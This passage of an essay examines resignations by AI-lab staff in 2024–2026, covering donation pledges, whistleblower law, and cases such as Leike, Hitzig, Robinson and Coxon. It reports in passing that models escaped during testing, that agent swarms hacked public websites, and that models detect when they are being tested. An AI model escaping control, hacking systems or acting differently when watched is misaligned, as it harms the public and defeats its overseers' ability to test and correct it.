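Some employees answer the charge of greed by donating. Canelakes (2026) reports in *'Voluntary, revocable'* that about half of Anthropic's staff take part in its equity donation programme, which matches pledged shares three to one for longer-serving employees and one to one for newer ones. She cites an estimate that staff have pledged about $23 billion. The seven founders separately promise to give away 80% of their equity, but the company describes those promises in its filing as "voluntary, revocable expressions" of intent. Even completed gifts may reach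 charities slowly, since many donors use funds with no deadline for paying out the money.

A generous donation match can give an altruistic employee more reason to stay at the lab than a selfish employee has. Suppose the researcher pledges half her shares, and the company matches them three for one as they vest. She gives $312,500 of the $625,000 that vests each quarter, and the company adds $937,500. If she leaves a quarter early, she loses the $312,500 she would have kept, and her charities lose $1.25 million.

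That could save about 250 lives at roughly $5,000 each, which is about what the charity evaluator GiveWell estimates for its best programmes. Over two years, the total would be 2,000 lives. This is a serious reason to stay, and it may be decisive for someone who thinks her work does little harm. The total is still far below the 17,000 lives attributed to a resignation in the invented example, but that estimate is so uncertain that the true figure could easily be below 2,000.

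The comparison also assumes that saving some people can make up for endangering others. MacAskill excluded reprehensible careers from his defence of taking harmful jobs in order to donate, so an employee can use it only if she thinks her lab's work is merely questionable. She can't use it if she thinks the lab is risking everyone's lives, because she then believes she is endangering people who have not agreed to the exchange.

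If a lab worker irrevocably gives away most of what she has, her donations answer the accusation that she stays to get rich. They do much less to make her judgement more reliable. According to Pollard, Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna, who fund Coefficient Giving, moved their Anthropic stake into a nonprofit to avoid profiting from it themselves. Their causes still gain, however, when the stake rises in value.

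One Anthropic employee, who has made a legally binding pledge to donate half their shares, says that owning none would barely weaken their altruistic reason to want the company to succeed, because colleagues with similar values hold so much more equity. If that is right, an employee who gives away every share will still have to guard against hoping that the lab's next model is safe for the sake of the many good causes that depend on it.

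## How people have left, and what followed

A worker who has decided to leave and can afford to still has to choose whom to tell, whether to go alone or with colleagues, and where to work next. The best-known departures from frontier labs have had very different results. One group who quit OpenAI created its biggest rival, while others got a week of news coverage but no visible change at the company.

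### Quietly or publicly, alone or together

Leaving quietly preserves friendships, references and the chance to return. Managers may also find it easier to act on a private memo than on a public attack, because nobody will see them giving in. But if they ignore the memo, outsiders never hear of it. A worker who avoids publicity can still report a danger to a regulator.

A worker who resigns publicly reaches people who have no other way to learn what insiders think. Speaking out works best right after she leaves, while journalists are interested and her knowledge is current. But the company may dispute her account, and some future employers will consider her a risk.

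People who leave together can confirm one another's story and share the cost of a lawyer, and the lab can't dismiss them as one unhappy employee. Organising this is risky because a colleague may tell a manager. A conditional pledge reduces that risk. An organiser could invite thirty researchers to each give a lawyer a signed resignation that takes effect only if at least twenty sign. If only eight sign, the lawyer destroys the letters and the lab never learns who signed.

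A worker can also leave alone and have colleagues who stay confirm what she says. In September 2026, such confirmation made one resignation much harder to dismiss.

### Where to go next

A safety researcher who moves to a rival lab keeps her access to strong models and may get more computing power or more freedom in her work. The same move by a capabilities researcher does little to slow the industry as a whole.

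Governments can acquire powers that no company would give a critic. Geoffrey Irving, who had worked on safety at OpenAI and Google DeepMind, became chief scientist of Britain's AI Security Institute. Government jobs pay less, though, and a new minister can change the work.

Outside evaluators are in between, since they examine the labs without working for them. Paul Christiano left OpenAI in 2021 and founded the Alignment Research Center. Beth Barnes, another former OpenAI researcher, built its evaluation team, which became METR, the nonprofit that assessed Anthropic's acceleration in October 2026. Miles Brundage, a senior policy adviser, left OpenAI in 2024 because he wanted more freedom to publish, and later founded an institute to promote independent audits. Such jobs may become easier to find, because a White House group called the SI Force has given frontier developers until 31 December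 to hire external safety auditors, according to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026). However, auditors depend on the labs for access and sometimes for fees, which gives them a reason to soften their criticism.

Campaigners are freer to speak. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of modern AI, left Google in May 2023 to speak freely. But he was already famous, and a less well-known researcher's inside knowledge will go out of date within months. Leaving AI altogether, as Sharma planned to do, may be right for someone who is exhausted or wants no more to do with the industry. It ends that person's contribution to the lab but does nothing else to reduce the danger.

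### What she can lawfully say

In the United States, a former employee can usually give her opinion of a company and discuss what it has published, unless she has signed a promise not to criticise it. She still can't freely reveal trade secrets or confidential documents. For example, she can fairly safely post that she thinks the company is moving too fast, but not the unreleased test result behind that opinion. A 2016 federal law lets her disclose a trade secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer to report a suspected breach of the law.

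California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, adds whistleblower protection for frontier developers' employees, but only those whose job includes assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents. Developers may not punish them for reporting a breach of the act or a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk, or use contracts to stop them from reporting either. A catastrophic risk is one involving more than 50 deaths or injuries or $1 billion in damage, according to *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026). To be protected, employees must report to the state attorney general, a federal authority, or someone in the company with authority over them or the power to investigate. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel.

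Suppose a safety tester and a pretraining researcher both learn that a model tried to escape during testing, and that their lab has published a report denying it. The tester can go to the attorney general under SB 53. The researcher probably isn't covered by that law's whistleblower clause. But SB 53 also makes it illegal for a lab to mislead the public about catastrophic risk, and an older California law protects any employee who reports a suspected breach of the law to a government agency. If the lab had instead published an accurate report, and the model were dangerous but legal, the tester might still be protected, but the researcher probably wouldn't be. Neither law was written to protect an employee who takes the story to a newspaper.

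No general federal law fills this gap. Sayidali and colleagues explain that the federal Whistleblower Protection Act covers only government employees, and that protections for private workers apply only to particular kinds of wrongdoing. Most state laws protect only reports of illegal conduct, though New York's covers more.

The main federal proposal is the U.S. Senate's *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (2025), which Chuck Grassley, a Republican, introduced on 15 May with senators from both parties. It would protect AI workers who report a "substantial and specific" danger to public health, public safety or national security, even if nobody has broken a law. A worker who suffered retaliation could get her job back and receive twice her lost pay, according to Legisletter's summary, *AI Whistleblower Protection Act*. The summary, from June 2026, lists no action on the bill since its referral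 to a committee. Also in June 2026, Grassley and Chris Coons, a Democrat, proposed nearly identical protections as an amendment to the annual defence bill, this time covering contractors too. The amendment was still a proposal in August, so an employee should ask a lawyer whether it survived in the final bill before relying on it.

Two other laws may help some workers. Now that Anthropic is a listed company, federal law protects its staff if they report that it has deceived investors, which could include deceiving them about safety. In Britain, where Google DeepMind is based, the law protects workers who reasonably report that someone's health or safety is likely to be in danger, and a confidentiality agreement can't remove that protection. Workers there qualify much more easily if they report to their employer or a regulator than if they go to the press.

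### The group that founded Anthropic

Dario Amodei ran research at OpenAI until the end of 2020. In 2021 he, his sister Daniela and five other former colleagues founded Anthropic. He has said that arguing with someone else's vision is unproductive and he preferred to pursue his own with people he trusted. He denies that the group left because of OpenAI's deal with Microsoft or because they objected to selling products.

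Anthropic has presented itself as the more responsible company ever since, as Huamani (2026) notes in *Anthropic researcher's resignation sends warning about the dangers of AI development*. Some early evidence supports that claim. Anthropic had a working version of its chatbot Claude in the summer of 2022 but did not release it until March 2023, months after ChatGPT had started the rush to release chatbots.

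Critics reply that the founders responded to a dispute about safety by starting another competitor. OpenAI lost several of its most careful researchers, and the industry gained a company that had to build frontier models to have influence. Five years later, Anthropic sells some of the strongest models, and each company cites the other as a reason to hurry. Defenders can answer that OpenAI would have been racing Google anyway, with fewer safety practices to copy. Nobody can observe a world without Anthropic, so this argument is unlikely to be settled. But no other departure from a frontier lab has changed the industry as much, and the change came from what the founders built afterwards. If they had left for other fields, OpenAI would have replaced most of them within a year or so.

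### Jan Leike and the "right to warn"

Jan Leike and Ilya Sutskever led OpenAI's superalignment team, which studied how to control AI systems much smarter than people. OpenAI set up the team in 2023 and promised it a fifth of the computing power the company had secured by then. Leike resigned in May 2024, saying that the team had struggled to get enough computing power and that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". Sutskever left the same week, and OpenAI dissolved the team.

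By the end of the month, Leike was leading similar research at Anthropic, a competitor. OpenAI had also announced a board committee on safety soon after his criticism, but its members included Sam Altman, the chief executive, which made it a weak answer to a complaint about the company's priorities. Altman left the committee that September.

In June 2024, eleven current and former OpenAI employees and two from Google DeepMind published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. They asked AI companies to drop agreements that forbid criticism, to let staff raise concerns anonymously with boards, regulators and independent experts, and not to punish people who went public after other routes had failed. The signatories pointed out that ordinary whistleblower laws protect reports of illegal acts, while many of the risks that worried them were not yet illegal.

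Platformer found the accusations thin. In the accompanying New York Times article, Kokotajlo, one of the organisers, made only one specific complaint, which was that some employees believed Microsoft had released a version of GPT-4 in Bing without proper testing. Microsoft denied this, but later acknowledged that it had run a small test without the approval of the safety board it shared with OpenAI. Platformer also pointed out that the confidentiality agreements the signatories were protesting against may have kept them from saying more.

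OpenAI responded that it welcomed rigorous debate, and it set up an anonymous hotline for staff concerns. The letter may also have influenced Grassley's bill eleven months later. In the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Support Grows for AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, his office complained that restrictive severance and nondisclosure agreements deter AI workers from coming forward, which is very close to what the signatories had said. But more than two years after the letter, the bill still had not left committee.

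### Hitzig on advertising, Robinson on trial and error

Zoë Hitzig resigned from OpenAI in February 2026 after two years as a researcher, announcing her departure in a New York Times essay that opposed the company's plan to put advertisements in ChatGPT. According to CNN's summary, she argued that people had told the chatbot about their medical fears, relationships and religious beliefs because they thought it had no ulterior motive. OpenAI had promised to label the advertisements and keep them from influencing answers. Hitzig compared the company to Facebook and expected the promise to weaken, because advertising revenue would give OpenAI "strong incentives to override its own rules", as quoted by Tech Brew. She also suggested alternatives, including charging businesses more to fund free access and putting users' data under independent control.

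Neither CNN nor Tech Brew reported where she was going next. OpenAI was already introducing the advertisements when her essay appeared, and there is no sign that she changed the company's plans. But outsiders could judge her argument for themselves, because she described a product they could see and a motive they could understand, and made a prediction they can check against what OpenAI does with its advertising rules.

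Hitzig was one of several people who left that week. Writing about them as a group, Tech Brew predicted that employees who "gesture vaguely at existential concerns" and then disappear would not slow AI. That describes some resignations fairly, but not Hitzig's.

David Robinson's resignation from OpenAI's safety team became public at the start of October. In his *Atlantic* essay, he praised his former colleagues but complained of the rush from launch to launch, and cited OpenAI's failure to stop its AI from going rogue during testing. He urged labs to run like nuclear plants, which he said use layers of backup and slow planning so that one human mistake can't cause a disaster. According to Constantin, OpenAI answered that it was tightening security in its research systems, working more with outside testers and improving its live monitoring of models. Constantin does not mention a new employer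 for Robinson.

In the same week, OpenAI cancelled the launch of a new version of its Astra model because it had failed the company's own safety tests. The failed tests are enough to explain the decision, so the timing alone is no reason to credit Robinson. The cancellation is also evidence against part of his case, since a company that cared only about launches would have launched the model anyway.

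### Jacob Coxon's seven posts

Coxon resigned from Anthropic on 8 September 2026 and explained why in seven posts on X that evening. He had spent three years on pretraining research at OpenAI and Anthropic. He wrote that neither company was acting responsibly and that both were "gambling with our lives" by racing toward AI that could improve itself. He expected AI systems to soon be able to hack anything, transform whole fields overnight and acquire real power and resources.

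He also wrote that the people building AI earnestly think it could kill everyone by the end of the decade, and that executives express fears in private that they tone down for the press. This claim about insiders' beliefs was his most newsworthy, because other employees could confirm or deny it.

In a post quoted by paddo (2026) in *I Agree With Jacob*, Coxon suggested that the solution might require "a temporary ban on improving model capabilities". He then asked researchers at the labs whether they should put their heads down because the technology was coming anyway, or "take this moment to call for different conditions". Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are "gambling with our lives"*, read this as a call to follow Coxon's lead. But Coxon's words could also mean staying and demanding change, so he asked for less than the campaigners who want every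 lab employee to resign.

The next day he told Axios that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to stay ahead of its competitors. He feared that it would in the future, because a company under pressure to race would have to cut corners in overseeing its models. He also described colleagues' attitudes to OpenAI and China as sometimes excessively paranoid, and said that models now routinely detect when someone is testing them (Axios, *Anthropic whistleblower gave up his equity to leave the company*, 2026).

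His claim that neither company was acting responsibly is consistent with this admission if the race itself is irresponsible, since a lab could follow all its procedures and still be building something it can't control. But Coxon was not a whistleblower in the usual sense, because he reported no broken rule or hidden test. Someone who thinks the danger is small would find little in his posts to change their mind.

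The Associated Press reported more than 100 million views overnight, and by 13 September paddo counted 169 million. Leike's 2024 resignation post had received 6.1 million views and Sharma's about 1 million (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet*). X counts a view each time a post appears on a screen, so the number of people who saw it may be far below 169 million, and even fewer will have read all seven posts.

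### What critics said about him

Some critics said that Coxon had not been at Anthropic long enough to judge it, and some put his stay at only six weeks. According to paddo, the Daily Caller reported that he started in July 2026. Coxon said he had been there four months, which means he started in about May, and the vesting date he gave for his shares fits May but not July. Although both figures come from him, May is more likely, because he gave them on the record to a reporter and Anthropic could easily have corrected them.

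He stayed only four months, and his job was to make models more capable, not to study whether they were safe. Those limitations matter less because his Anthropic colleagues Hubinger and Marks publicly backed his main claim within a day, and a third, Joe Benton, called his account "broadly accurate".

Other critics noticed how well organised the publicity was. The Wall Street Journal published an exclusive quoting Coxon 18 minutes before his first post, and three accounts that focus on AI policy shared the thread with comments within 15 minutes. As paddo points out, this looks like an ordinary press embargo, in which a journalist gets a story early and agrees when to publish it, as often happens with product launches. It shows that Coxon planned his announcement and probably had help, so the early attention was not spontaneous, but it has no bearing on whether he was right. Some critics also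 alleged that safety groups had funded him through fellowships, but paddo found the evidence for that weaker.

Critics again called such warnings marketing. Curi, Mills and Fried (2026), in *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans*, report that critics also think the labs want to attract regulation that would protect them from smaller competitors. That could be an executive's motive, but it is an unlikely one for Coxon, because he had just given up his Anthropic shares and was asking for a possible ban on the company's main activity.

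Forlini (2026) complained in Fortune that Coxon had frightened the public without answering the obvious question of what people should do. Coxon did name a policy and make a request of lab researchers, but he gave everyone else very little to act on. He didn't tell readers who wanted to help which law to support.

### How politicians and chief executives responded

Within about two days, Republican senator Ted Cruz had called the risk "scary as hell". Bernie Sanders was working on a bill to pause AI development. In Britain, a former Treasury minister called for an international treaty on superintelligence, and a Labour MP proposed a ban on "out-of-control" development. Lichtenberg found that no earlier resignation had produced such a quick response from both sides of politics.

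By 14 September, Senate negotiators were discussing whether to make AI companies show that they were taking reasonable precautions, as Rozen (2026) reported in *US senators weigh requiring AI giants to commit to preventing catastrophe*. Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal pressed for a vote on their bill for a federal programme to assess advanced models. In the House, Ted Lieu promoted a bill to require a "kill switch" that lets a human shut down an AI system.

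House Speaker Mike Johnson and President Trump were less receptive. Johnson warned against smothering innovation and signalled that the House would not act before a recess that lasted until after the November elections. Trump wrote that the idea of AI destroying humanity was a hoax (Solender, *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*, 2026). The Senate talks had stalled by 29 September, three weeks after Coxon's posts (Everett and Gold, *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*, 2026).

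Interest continued. In October the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter* reported that six AI companies had signed an accord with the White House. By 4 December members of Congress had put forward three serious proposals for regulating frontier AI, all of which would let the government block dangerous models. One of them, a draft called the SAFE AI Act, would also put government evaluators inside the labs and let a federal agency limit how fast models' abilities grow. It comes as close as any proposal to what Coxon wanted, but it has only one Republican backer, and most of its measures would take effect 18 months after it passed. Congress has passed none of the three.

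Amodei responded more directly than any other chief executive. Days after the resignation he published his essay on pacing the frontier, and on 13 September he told CNN that he agreed with Coxon "much more than I disagree with him". Altman backed the essay's plan. But the two chief executives agreed with Coxon more about the danger than about what to do. Coxon had raised the possibility of a ban on more capable models, while Amodei wrote that pacing did not mean halting training. Anthropic did later give outside evaluators access and delay a training run, so paddo goes too far in concluding that Amodei's agreement required no sacrifice and changed nothing. Still, both companies kept training stronger models, and Anthropic listed its shares in November as planned.

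### Attention, change and cause

It is hard to show that Coxon changed American politics, because much of what followed his resignation had begun earlier. Sanders was already drafting his bill. Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, had called for voluntary slowdowns and binding rules two days before Coxon posted. More than a thousand lab employees had signed the letter on pacing in July, soon after the events described in the Center for AI Safety's *Internal Models Escape OpenAI and Anthropic*.

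Those escapes are the main difficulty, because they probably influenced Coxon, the chief executives and Congress. Hawley and Blumenthal said they were demanding a vote because swarms of AI agents had hacked public websites. A coalition letter to Senate leaders, published by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026), cited both the summer's incidents and "multiple whistleblower accounts". Its signatories, who included Consumer Reports and Common Cause, may not have known which had mattered more to them.

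The public had also become more willing to listen. Lichtenberg points out that most Americans had turned against new data centres in early 2026, around the time Sharma resigned. By September, 64% of respondents in one survey opposed building them quickly and 77% worried about electricity prices. Lichtenberg also describes what the scholars Timur Kuran and Cass Sunstein call an availability cascade, in which people find a claim more plausible because they keep hearing it. True and false claims can both spread this way, so the size of Coxon's audience is not evidence of whether he was right. Another researcher might post the same words next year and reach hardly anyone.

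A change is easier to credit to a departure when it satisfies a specific demand, follows quickly, and has no other obvious cause. When OpenAI backed down over its exit agreements in May 2024, the change met all three conditions. It came within days of Vox's report on the terms that Kokotajlo had refused, and no legislation, market pressure or accident explains the timing.

Nothing that followed Coxon's resignation passes the test as clearly. Coxon may still have had more influence than Kokotajlo, because shifting a whole debate slightly could matter more than fixing one contract. But OpenAI could fix its contracts easily, without delaying any model. A frontier lab would have to give up a great deal to slow down, and no lab has clearly done so because someone left.

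### Why some resignations counted for more

| Person | Specific evidence | Visible cost | Confirmation from inside |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo, 2024 | The contract terms | Most of his family's wealth at risk | The company's own memo |
| Leike, 2024 | A shortage of computing power for his team | Small, since he soon joined Anthropic | The other team leader left too |
| Hitzig, 2026 | A visible product and its incentives | Her job | Little in public |
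| Robinson, 2026 | Failures in testing that were already public | His job | General warnings from other staff |
| Coxon, 2026 | Little | Unvested shares | Named senior colleagues, within a day |

Specific evidence seems to have mattered most when someone wanted a company to change, though five cases are too few to prove anything and they differ in many other ways. Outsiders could read OpenAI's contract and see what was wrong with it, and the company could hardly deny having written it. When a warning is general, managers can agree with it and change nothing.

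Visibly giving up money helps for a different reason. A person who gives up a fortune probably means what she says, so it is harder to accuse her of advertising her employer's product or her own next job. She can still be badly mistaken about AI. Leike gave up less money than Kokotajlo, but he knew far more about how OpenAI treated its safety research.

Coxon had little specific evidence, but his colleagues' replies largely made up for it. Paddo credits the replies with the enormous reach of Coxon's posts, though they can't fully explain it, because the posts spread overnight and the Journal's article helped. The replies also let the public hear directly from Hubinger and Marks what they believed, when Coxon could only say what he thought his colleagues believed. Both were still working at Anthropic, so nobody could attribute their statements to bitterness about a job they had left.

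The most widely noticed resignation therefore owed part of its effect to people who had stayed. If every worried researcher at Anthropic had left in the spring, Coxon would have had no colleagues to back him up in September. A researcher who plans to leave can find out beforehand whether a colleague who is staying would confirm her account under their own name. She would also do well to include one fact she can lawfully publish and one request her lab could grant within a month, so everyone can see whether it does.
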